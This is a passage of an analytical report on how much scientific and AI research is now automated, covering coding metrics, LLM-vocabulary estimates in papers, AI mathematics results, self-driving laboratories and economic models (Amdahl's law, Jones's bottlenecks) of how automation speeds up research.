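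The share of code written by AI also leaves out how much help the AI needed. An engineer who corrects an agent five times before accepting its work may still record the code as written by AI. OpenAI's agents fail at three quarters of the tasks that involve writing code for running models. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude succeeded without correction at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it in coding sessions, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. The two companies' figures can't be compared directly, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person, and each company relies on its own AI to judge success.

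### Agents waiting for people

Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The figure comes from *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a study of Anthropic's own workforce by Nathan Wilmers and colleagues, which the company published in October 2026.

At that rate, a session open for five hours contains about one hour of work by Claude. The session would still take four and a half hours if Claude worked twice as fast, but only three if people replied twice as fast. This fits the index, where most work was at level 3, meaning Claude often has to stop because a person makes the decisions.

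The 80% figure doesn't necessarily mean people are struggling to keep up. A 40-hour work week covers only 24% of the week's 168 hours, so a session kept open all week would be idle 76% of the time even if Claude worked through every office hour. Someone with five sessions open may also be happy to let four of them wait, since an idle session costs very little. Determining whether people are the bottleneck would require knowing how long sessions sit idle while their users are at work, and whether the results were urgent. The finding does show that counts of open sessions can greatly overstate how much work AI is doing.

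### Time, money and decisions

Several of the measures that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 would avoid these problems. One is how researchers spend their time, which companies could record with automatic time-tracking software. If AI has taken over coding, people should spend fewer hours on it and more on planning or checking. A large increase in easily produced code would affect this measure only if people had to review it, and those extra hours would be recorded too. Companies would have to develop the software and deal with privacy objections.

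OpenAI's November update included similar data. TechRadar reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September, partly because OpenAI hired more people and partly because existing staff changed their focus. But this groups work by subject, so a safety researcher who wrote code all day in January and reviewed an agent's code all day in September would be counted the same way in both months.

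Another proposed measure is the capital share, which is computing's share of all spending on AI research and development. Automation should raise it, but so do larger training runs. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how companies divide their computing power between activities. Automation should shift more of it towards running models inside the company. A rise in the capital share is probably due to automation if most of the new computing power goes to agents that do research, but if it goes to one large training run, who does the work may not have changed.

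OpenAI's spending figures allow a rough version of this calculation for a single researcher. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Assuming that researcher costs $2,000 a day to employ, AI's share of the combined cost rose from 23% in August to 55% in October. The real share is probably lower, because OpenAI doesn't pay its own retail prices. It may be much higher for the heaviest tenth of users, who each used at least $23,000 of AI a day.

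These averages give little weight to rare but important decisions. Deciding whether to start a huge training run might be one of the 15,000 tasks in Anthropic's sample, yet it determines the purpose of thousands of the others. Chan and colleagues recommend a short survey after each such decision, asking how much people relied on AI and how carefully they checked its advice. AI could lead 26% of the work both at a company where it has no part in these decisions and at a very different one where managers approve whatever it recommends.

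The number of researchers is much easier to track. A fall would suggest that AI is replacing them, but a rise would be weak evidence either way, because a growing company can automate a great deal and still hire. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, computing use and the capital share relatively easy for companies to measure. They suggest that companies report computing use and the capital share to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals, because some of this information is commercially sensitive.

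## How much of other science and engineering is done by AI

Anthropic and OpenAI keep detailed records of the work AI does, but few universities or laboratories do. Estimates for the rest of science therefore rely on signs of AI use in published papers and public code, and on the usage logs of AI companies. They suggest that AI has helped with the text of almost nine in ten recent biomedical papers, but with much less of the research behind them. Mathematics has changed far more suddenly, while laboratory experiments still depend heavily on people.

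### The words in scientific papers

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve", "crucial" and "potential". One use of "crucial" doesn't show that AI helped write a paper, but if the word quickly becomes more common across a million papers, AI is the most likely reason. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) searched about 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 for 379 such words.

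A straight line fitted to the share of papers that contained a word between 2018 and 2022, then extended to later years, gives an estimate of how common the word would have been without language models. By this estimate, "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%.

The gap of 17 points understates AI's role, because some of the abstracts that AI edited would have contained "these" anyway. Only the other 67% of abstracts could gain the word, so a better estimate is

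AI-assisted share ≥ (actual share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

This gives a minimum of 17 ÷ 67, or about 25%. The true share is probably higher, because AI can edit an abstract without adding "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that used any of a larger group of words, and chose the group that gave the highest estimate without too much statistical error. Nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain a word from that group, so the minimum should be close to the true share. On simulated papers, the method came within 2 percentage points of the right answer.

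By this method, AI helped with 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and the share reached 89% in December 2025. The share rose very fast over these three years, but without a single leap.

The 89% is the share of papers in which AI helped with any of the text. In random passages of 255 words, the December figure was about 40%, ranging from 32% in Methods sections to 68% in Discussion sections. The 40% may be too low, because short passages have less room for the words AI overuses. But using a chatbot to correct grammar leaves the same kind of trace as having it write the paragraph. The share for 2025 was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere, which suggests that many authors wanted help with their English.

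Older estimates are much lower, mainly because of their methods. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), an earlier study from Kobak's group, found that AI had processed at least 10% of abstracts in 2024, a figure the group later raised to 13.5%. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) also puts the share at around 10% of papers for that year. The new method gives 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers in 2024. Much of the difference between the old 13.5% and the new 89% therefore comes from the change of method and from counting whole papers.

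Liang and colleagues instead had language models generate text, measured how often each word appeared in it, and estimated the mix of human and AI writing that best matched the published papers. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) summarises their study of 950,000 papers, in which AI use rose steadily up to 2024 and grew fastest in computer science. Their estimates for early 2024 ranged from 7% in the Nature group of journals to 17% in computer science preprints. The method's weakness is that its estimates depend on which models and prompts produce the sample text. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies of this kind got 18% and 35% for the same set of abstracts.

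Estimating AI use from word frequencies depends on human vocabulary continuing along its old trend. People may have picked up AI's favourite words from reading its prose, or begun to avoid them so as not to sound like a chatbot, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Surveys provide some support for these estimates. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70% of the researchers who responded said they used language models for help with writing.

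Writing is also only part of research. It took 15 hours of the hypothetical 100-hour project, so even if AI wrote every word, it would take over only 15% of the original work.

### AI as a research method

Those figures would not include a physicist who trains a neural network to analyse her measurements and then writes up the results unaided. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to count such work in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature later accepted. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts whether a paper used AI methods, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, as using AI.

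That is an average over 45 years, and the current share must be well above it. Hao and colleagues find that the share grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology over the period, and that growth sped up with deep learning and again with generative AI. These multiples are uncertain because the shares in 1980 were tiny, so a few misclassified papers could change them a lot. The definition of AI is also broad enough to include principal component analysis, a statistical technique older than electronic computers.

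Research that used AI may have relied on it for almost everything or for only one graph, so team size is a slightly better guide to whether AI replaces people. Papers that used AI had 19% fewer authors on average, with 31% fewer junior scientists and 11% fewer established ones. This is consistent with AI doing some of the work that junior researchers used to do, but computational projects may simply need fewer people than a large field study or a clinical trial.

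Hao and colleagues also find that papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics and cluster in fields where data are plentiful. If that continues, AI could take over a large share of the work in data-rich fields while barely affecting those where someone first has to collect the data.

### Public code

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) measured the share of new public code that AI writes in *Who is using AI to code?* They studied Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. To get matching examples of human and AI code, they took functions written by people, mostly in 2018, had one language model describe each in English, and had a second write a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Given one function of each kind, it would rate the AI's as more likely to be AI-written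 about 96% of the time.

AI's share of new Python functions in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, which gives the figures from the version of the study published in Science. The share was 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China, though the figure for China may be inaccurate because many programmers there use a different website from the one studied.

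Daniotti and colleagues report that the American share rose sharply soon after the releases of GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant), ChatGPT and GPT-4. Programmers can start using a new model the day it comes out, so new abilities can quickly raise the automated share. Even with these jumps, the share took about two years to rise by 24 points.

The data end in 2024, so 29% is a poor guide to the present. Most of the rise in AI-written code at Anthropic came after that, as programmers moved from tools that suggest code to agents that write whole programs. The study also leaves out private code and every language except Python, and it does not separate scientific software from websites and hobby projects. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the version of the study in Science, estimates that AI raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6%, much less than its share of the code.

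### What scientists use Claude for

Usage logs cover tasks that don't show up in papers or code. *Economic primitives* (2026), the January edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, matched a million Claude conversations from November 2025 to tasks in O*NET, a database of occupations. In these and earlier samples combined, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. The figure barely changed in the March edition.

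This is a low bar, because a task could count as covered if it appeared in as few as 15 of the million conversations. Anthropic therefore introduced a stricter measure, which it calls effective AI coverage:

effective coverage = the sum over all tasks of (share of working time × Claude's success rate)

Tasks that do not appear in the conversations count as zero. Suppose a microbiologist spends 60% of her time on experiments, 10% on managing the laboratory, 20% on analysing data and 10% on reports. If Claude can help only with the analysis and the reports, its coverage is two tasks out of four, or 50%. If it succeeds at 65% of the analysis and 70% of the reports, its effective coverage is 20%.

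Those numbers are invented, but Anthropic finds the same problem in real jobs. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks but not their most time-consuming one, hands-on research with specialised equipment. It covers more of radiologists' work than a count of tasks would suggest, because it often succeeds at interpreting images and preparing reports, which take up much of their time.

These success rates have the same two weaknesses as OpenAI's. An AI judged whether each task succeeded, and the rates cover only tasks that people chose to hand over to AI. A successful conversation also doesn't necessarily replace any work. In Anthropic's example, a conversation can match a teacher's task of giving a lecture without reducing the time the teacher spends lecturing.

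Anthropic's June 2026 edition adds a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Around 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, so the result is weak evidence about scientists in general.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a later study that looked at research directly. Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions and found that 33.7% were for data analysis. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, the share was 48.1%. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis. The scientists it surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

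AI use in science therefore seems concentrated in a large task, but not in the tasks scientists think matter most. The 33.7% doesn't show how much of the analysis AI does, because it would be the same whether every researcher used Claude for one hour a week or forty.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest candidate for a sudden change in a whole field. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems whose answers a program can check, and its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. The best AI model solved about 5% of Tier 4 in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026.

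Epoch AI corrected many of the problems between those dates, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But even if errors had made half of the original problems impossible, the first score would have been only about 10% on the rest. Models improving at this pace in log-odds would go from 20% to 80% in about six months, compared with 27 months in the illustration from METR's data.

AI has also solved open problems in mathematics. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. The model found arrangements with far more pairs than Erdős had expected. OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a companion paper. One of the nine,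 Timothy Gowers, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

Around the beginning of August, OpenAI released ten more results, in fields from geometry to cryptography. The company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an early version of Astra found the arguments and that people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step.

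A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, and in one respect better than peer review, because a tired referee can skip a step. But someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the problem mathematicians care about. When noze described the ten results, their status was "agent-reviewed" and peer review had not begun. Other complaints were about scholarship, which Lean can't check. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians were unhappy with the company's approach and its lack of academic rigour.

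The success rate behind the ten results is also unknown. OpenAI says finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison takes to mean per solution. He notes that the company did not disclose how many other problems it spent that much on without solving them. If the model failed at nine problems for every one it solved, each result cost about $20,000. That would still be cheap for an important theorem, but the model would be much less reliable than the list of successes suggests.

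In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with Lean proofs, but the company warns that the others could contain errors. Experts can't give all of them the attention the May result received. At nine readers each, the manuscripts would need about 6,500 expert readings.

These results cover several parts of a mathematician's work: finding a proof, writing it up and translating it into a form that a computer can check. They are weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising question, invent a useful concept or explain why a result matters. It can also be hard to tell how much of the work the AI did and how much people did. First Proof, a test that mathematicians set up earlier in 2026, barred people from giving the AI mathematical help, but Scientific American reports that some entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues with people.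 OpenAI's attempt used "expert feedback" from mathematicians. Lauren Williams of Harvard University, who helped set up the test, asked how anyone could judge the human and AI contributions once people were involved.

AI's ability to prove theorems has therefore risen about as steeply as any ability covered by this evidence, but the automated share of mathematics is much less certain. Mathematicians publish tens of thousands of papers a year, so 722 manuscripts would be at most a few per cent of them. The manuscripts also came from one company's project, so they are little evidence of how much work other mathematicians have handed over to AI. That share could rise quickly, because mathematicians need no new equipment to use a model and Lean can do much of the work of checking the proofs.

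### Self-driving laboratories

Experimental science has no equivalent of Lean, because testing an idea requires physical work such as mixing chemicals or growing cells. In a self-driving laboratory, robots do this work, and software interprets the results and chooses the next experiment, as Adam did with yeast. People still set the goal, supply materials and confirm important findings.

The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. Its software proposed recipes based on published research. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients and X-rayed the product, and the software identified it. If a recipe failed, the software suggested another. In November 2023, the A-Lab's developers reported in Nature that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted.

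Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They argued that the software had analysed much of the X-ray data incorrectly, and that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than predicted. The developers replied that they had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that people could analyse the data better.

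The dispute shows why counting experiments can mislead. The A-Lab did nearly all of the routine physical work, so close to 100% of its experiments were automated. But if the critics are right, it made no new materials. In that case, the robots worked well enough, but a mistake in interpretation invalidated the project's main result.

Later systems have used language models in more of the research process, though people often still do part of it. In 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse described Robin, an AI system that proposed an existing eye drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin generated the hypotheses and analysed the data, but people carried out the experiments. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported automating more of the cycle. GPT-5 designed tests of more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's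 automated laboratory ran them, and the cost of the protein fell by about 40%. Staff still had to handle materials and improve the procedures.

That is a long way from automating laboratory science in general. Robots are well suited to the Ginkgo experiments, which all used tiny amounts of liquid on standard plates, but not to surgery on mice, fieldwork or repairing a faulty instrument. To automate, an ordinary laboratory may have to replace much of its equipment. Self-driving laboratories probably perform a very small share of the world's experiments, though there seems to be no reliable count.

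### Why the figures don't add up to one share

The table below gives the latest value of each measure.

| Field | Measure | Latest value | Date | What the value leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical writing | Papers with signs of AI-assisted text | 89% | December 2025 | How much of the text AI changed, and all other research work |
| Natural sciences | Papers that use AI methods | 0.75% | Average for 1980–2025 | The current rate, and how much of each project AI did |
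| Software | New public Python functions in the US written by AI | 29% | End of 2024 | Private code, other languages and most work by coding agents |
| All occupations | Jobs in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of tasks | 49% | February 2026 | Time spent, success and whether AI replaced any work |
| Research with Claude | Sessions for data analysis | 33.7% | Published November 2026 | Work done without Claude, and how much of the analysis it did |
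| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 problems solved by the best model | 97.6% | September 2026 | Choosing problems, developing concepts and actual use by mathematicians |
| Mathematics | Manuscripts written by OpenAI's unreleased model | 722 | October 2026 | Failed attempts, and errors in results without a formal check |
| Laboratory science | Experiments done by self-driving laboratories | No reliable count | – | – |

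Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because they are shares of different things: papers, functions, jobs, sessions and test problems. They also overlap, since a single biology project can produce an AI-edited paper, AI-written code and Claude sessions, and so appear in three rows.

To combine them, we would need to know how many hours each task takes and how much of it AI does. Suppose a biology project would take 1,000 hours without AI: 700 in the laboratory, 150 on data analysis, 100 on writing and 50 on planning. If AI does 40 hours of the analysis and 30 hours of the writing, it has automated 7% of the work. A mathematician who has a model find and write up a proof might automate well over half of her project. A count of papers with AI-assisted text would treat the two projects the same, as one paper each.

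## How the automated share changes the speed of research

The speedup from automating research depends mainly on how much work remains for people, so each further percentage point of automation can add more speed than the last. For example, a biologist who hands AI 7% of her work can work at most about 8% faster, while a mathematician who hands over 90% could work up to ten times as fast. The size of the increase also depends on how fast the machines are and on whether a laboratory can make up for a slow task by doing more of the others.

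### Amdahl's law

The simplest calculation takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer. He argued in 1967 that extra processors could speed up a program only so far, because some of its steps have to run one after another. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose machines do a share s of a project k times faster than people did. If the project used to take one unit of time, the machines' part now takes s ÷ k and the people's part still takes 1 − s, so

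speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

In the hypothetical 100-hour project, machines take over coding and monitoring, which used to take 70 hours. If the machines are ten times faster than a person, that work takes 7 hours. The rest still takes 30, so the project takes 37 hours and is 2.7 times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast machines would make it only 3.3 times as fast, because the other 30 hours of work would remain.

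| Share of the original time that machines take over | Speed-up if machines are ten times faster | Speed-up if machines are infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

To calculate the speedup, the automated share has to be a share of the time that tasks took before automation. Using AI's share of new code, for example, would greatly overstate the speedup.

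A steady rise in the automated share can produce a late surge in speed. Suppose infinitely fast machines take over another 10% of the original work every year. Research goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. Each year's automation saves ten hours on a project that originally took 100. In the first year that cuts the project from 100 hours to 90, but in the ninth it cuts it from 20 to 10, which doubles the speed.

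Most of the surge disappears if the machines are only ten times faster than people. The speed-up is then 1.8 after five years, 5.3 after nine, and 10 after full automation in the tenth year. By the ninth year the project takes 19 hours, 9 of which are machine work, so automating the remaining human tasks less than doubles the speed.

The surge also requires machines to take over the last tasks as quickly as the first. Suppose they instead take over half of the remaining work every two years, so that their share goes from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 94%. With infinitely fast machines, the speed-up then doubles every two years, from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, so growth is rapid but its rate is constant.

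Machines also speed up some tasks much more than others. A robot can run an entire cell experiment without making the cells grow any faster, so the automated share can rise without research getting faster. With several kinds of work, the overall speed-up is 1 / (s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + …), where s is each kind's share of the original research time and k is how many times faster machines make it.

Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Anthropic weights each kind of task by the staff time spent on it, so its automation percentages are roughly shares of time. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work and collaborated closely on about 64%. If Claude made the first group ten times faster and the second 1.5 times faster, research would go 1.8 times faster. If it sped up only the first group, research would go 1.3 times faster. Both speedups are my assumptions,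 and current staff time already leaves out hours that AI has saved, so this does not estimate Anthropic's actual acceleration.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Amdahl's law builds in one particular assumption about how tasks depend on each other. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lets that dependence vary. His model has three main quantities: the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. If people put the same effort into each of their tasks as before, the speed-up is

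speed-up = [(1 − s) + s × k^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ)

The quantity ρ, which Jones calls θ, describes the bottlenecks. At ρ = 1, a laboratory could replace all its experiments with extra reading and lose nothing. As ρ falls below zero, the slowest tasks matter more. At ρ = −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks and are ten times as productive as people. If tasks substitute moderately for each other (ρ near 0), research goes 7.9 times as fast. If they substitute less easily (ρ = −1), it goes 5.3 times as fast. If a project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, research goes no faster.

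The gain could be zero. Suppose a laboratory has ten specialists who each complete a different part of a project every month. If machines make nine of them ten times as productive, the tenth still completes one part a month, so the laboratory still finishes one project a month and the other parts pile up.

This assumes that the nine specialists don't help the tenth. Jones's own calculations allow a laboratory to move its budget between tasks, which gives

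speed-up = [(1 − s) + s × k^(−b)]^(−1 ÷ b), where b = ρ ÷ (ρ − 1)

The table compares the two assumptions when machines do 90% of the tasks.

| How tasks combine | k = 10, effort per task fixed | k = 10, effort can move | k unlimited, effort per task fixed | k unlimited, effort can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate substitution (ρ near 0) | 7.9 | 7.9 | no limit | no limit |
| Stronger bottlenecks (ρ = −1) | 5.3 | 6.8 | 10 | 100 |
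| Every task indispensable | 1 | 5.3 | 1 | 10 |

Moving effort between tasks matters most when every task is indispensable. In the example, a project used to cost ten months of specialists' pay. Nine of its parts now cost a tenth of a month's pay each, and the last still costs a full month's pay. The total is 1.9 months' pay, so the same budget pays for 5.3 times as many projects, which matches the result from Amdahl's law. The researcher in the 100-hour project gets this benefit automatically, because she can start on the next task whenever a machine saves her time.

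Real laboratories probably fall between the two assumptions. A programmer may be unable to run a clinical trial, and ten people choosing a research direction are unlikely to choose ten times as well as one. Hiring people with different skills also takes time, so the gain from moving effort to other tasks may come years after the automation.

Jones also works out what it would take to make research ten times faster. He assumes that ρ is −1, that people do half of all research tasks today, and that machines account for a third of research spending. Even infinitely productive machines would then have to take over about half of the tasks people do now. If machines took over 80% of those tasks, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. Infinitely productive machines would make research four times faster if they took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225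 times faster if they took over 90%.

Those limits assume that every machine in the laboratory improves, including microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI takes over no more human tasks, infinite productivity in all the tasks machines already do would make research 2.25 times faster. If AI does half of those tasks and the other instruments stay the same, infinite productivity in AI's half would make research only 1.44 times faster. Jones concludes that automating more kinds of task is likely to matter more than making AI extremely good at a few. His figures are for the initial gain, and the pace will later fall back somewhat if each discovery makes the next one harder.

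### Steady growth with more and more automation

Economists developed models of this kind to explain the growth of whole economies. Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) models firms that give a task to machines once machines become cheaper than workers. In the usual simplified version, tasks substitute moderately for each other, and growth speeds up as machines do more of them. That is hard to reconcile with US growth, which stayed fairly steady through more than a century of automation.

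*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, explains how automation can continue indefinitely while the economy grows at a steady rate. In its model, this can happen if tasks are complements (ρ below zero) and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The earlier example, in which machines took over half of the remaining work every two years, works the same way. Growth can still explode in the model if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

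Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe tasks as "weak links" because even infinite output of all the others can't make up for a missing one. In their model, if machines improve smoothly, a firm switches to them for a given task when they become as cheap as workers, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises later, as the machines keep improving faster than people do. The automated share of research could therefore rise well before its pace does. A new AI model that is already far cheaper or better than people when it arrives would be an exception.

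Automation raises productivity substantially over long periods. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra labour and capital explain) up to 2023. The exact percentage deserves little weight because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when tasks were automated, which they call a "heroic measurement".

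In their simulations of the future, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060, which happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Growth in their fastest scenario is 13% a year in 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, and argues in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that automation will come sooner than the simulations assume. The disagreement is largely about how quickly the automated share approaches 100%, which is an input to the formulas.

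### When quality multiplies

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find in *O-Ring Automation* that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. They use an O-ring model, in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one bad task can ruin an otherwise excellent product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. A worker who hands over one task has more time to do the others well, and automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next.

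Research could be automated suddenly even if machines improve gradually. Suppose a project succeeds only if both the experiment and the analysis are right, and a researcher gets each right half the time, so 25% of projects succeed. A laboratory can buy a machine for either task, and each machine's price equals the value of a 30-percentage-point increase in the success rate. Buying one isn't worthwhile, because even a perfect machine would raise the success rate by only 25 points, to 50%. Buying both becomes worthwhile once each is right more than about 92% of the time, because about 85% of projects then succeed, a gain of 60 points. As the machines gradually improve, the laboratory therefore buys none for years and then buys both at once.

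Both the automated share and the number of successful projects jump, although the machines' ability doesn't. The example leaves out the extra time the researcher could spend on her remaining task. Including it would make a single machine more attractive and could remove the jump. The jump also depends on the machines being expensive. If they cost almost nothing, the laboratory would buy the first one as soon as it did better than the researcher.

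Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, also use a multiplicative model, in which scientific productivity is the product of productivity in four stages (choosing questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing). Poor performance in any stage lowers the total, but if testing becomes ten times more productive, so does science as a whole, without the limits in Amdahl's law. This makes sense if a better question or design makes every later hour more valuable, but less sense if faster testing just leaves researchers waiting for new ideas. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain indispensable in some stages.

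### Can research avoid its slow steps?

The main objection to these calculations is that they start from a fixed list of tasks, while researchers can reorganise their work to avoid the slow ones. AI, like the electric motor, might bring its largest gains only after people redesign their work around it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out the argument that extra thought can replace some experiments in AI research, because researchers can choose experiments more carefully or try ideas on a small scale first. Suppose experiments take 10 hours of a 100-hour project and AI does everything else instantly. Amdahl's law gives a maximum speed-up of 10. If AI also designs the experiments so well that half become unnecessary, only 5 hours remain and the maximum rises to 20, even though AI has not automated any experiments.

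Jones and Tonetti's model can accommodate some redesign by treating it as a new procedure for an old task, as when farmers replaced hand tools with an ox and plough and later with a GPS-guided tractor. Farmers still till the soil, but much faster. Reorganising jobs can also help. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI which only reduces the loss of context can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of those tasks.

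Sceptics reply that research still needs physical experiments, computing power and judgement. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. Doctors can look at an earlier sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but someone has to establish that the sign predicts survival. Whitfill and Wu describe a similar argument about AI research, that new ideas eventually need experiments that use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running models as possible bottlenecks.

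Tadepalli shows how a shortage of chips could limit the pace of research even if AI could do almost every task. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers and has enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 300. Its total effort is then at most that of 400 researchers, four times what it had without AI. In his model, the company reaches this limit once AI can do 75% of the tasks. If AI then learns more tasks, the same chips are divided among more kinds of work, and the pace rises only if the company gets more chips or uses them more efficiently. Beyond that point, a sudden gain in ability could therefore raise the share of work AI can do without changing the pace.

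Judgement seems the least likely of the three limits to last. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices (a step in many statistical calculations) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may learn to make those decisions, and Claude's suggestions for the next step in an investigation have been improving. Good judgement also matters less where attempts are cheap and easy to check. Nobody can run a thousand clinical trials to see which approach works, but a mathematician can let AI try a thousand approaches to a proof and keep the one that passes the proof checker Lean.

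I think the objection shows that 1 ÷ (1 − s) is a poor guide to the maximum speed of research over decades, but the objection is much less convincing over a few years. Factories took decades to reorganise, and AlphaFold has barely changed the rate at which experimenters determine protein structures. AI companies can reorganise faster, but they still have a limited number of chips each month.

### Estimates of substitutability

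Economists usually measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). A value above 1 means plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of another, and a value below 1 means the scarce input becomes a bottleneck. The last column of the table shows what each estimate implies for the earlier example, in which machines do 90% of the tasks ten times as well and effort per task stays fixed.

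| Source | Basis of the estimate | σ | Speed-up in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Labour and capital across the economy | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Jones | Team members' contributions in many research fields | about 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Tadepalli | Economic models of automation | 0.61 | 6.4 |
| Whitfill and Wu, by amount of computing power | Staff and computing power at AI companies | 2.58 | 8.8 |
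| Whitfill and Wu, by number of large experiments | Staff and experiments at AI companies | about 0 | 1 |

The estimates measure different things, so the last column shows how much the choice of estimate matters and is not a range of forecasts. Jones's figure comes from his 2019 work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found bottlenecks in all of them, with ρ at about −1 in the median field. This is the most direct evidence about research in general, but it concerns how people of different ability combine in a team, and machines may combine with people differently.

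Some historical evidence supports a low value. Jones notes that inverting one large matrix would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much. Jones and Tonetti point out that the share of American business income going to computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably spend a growing share of their income on them as they became cheaper.

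*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more optimistic assumption, that σ is 1. Labour accounts for about 70% of research spending, so the paper assumes that each 1% increase in thinking, by people or AI, raises research effort by 0.7%. Ten times as much thinking would then produce five times as much research effort, and research effort could grow without limit as thinking increased. Delays of a few years between research and results would postpone the acceleration but not prevent it.

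Whitfill and Wu's two results come from the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that it can replace people. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of spending to these experiments, which suggests that staff can't substitute for large experiments.

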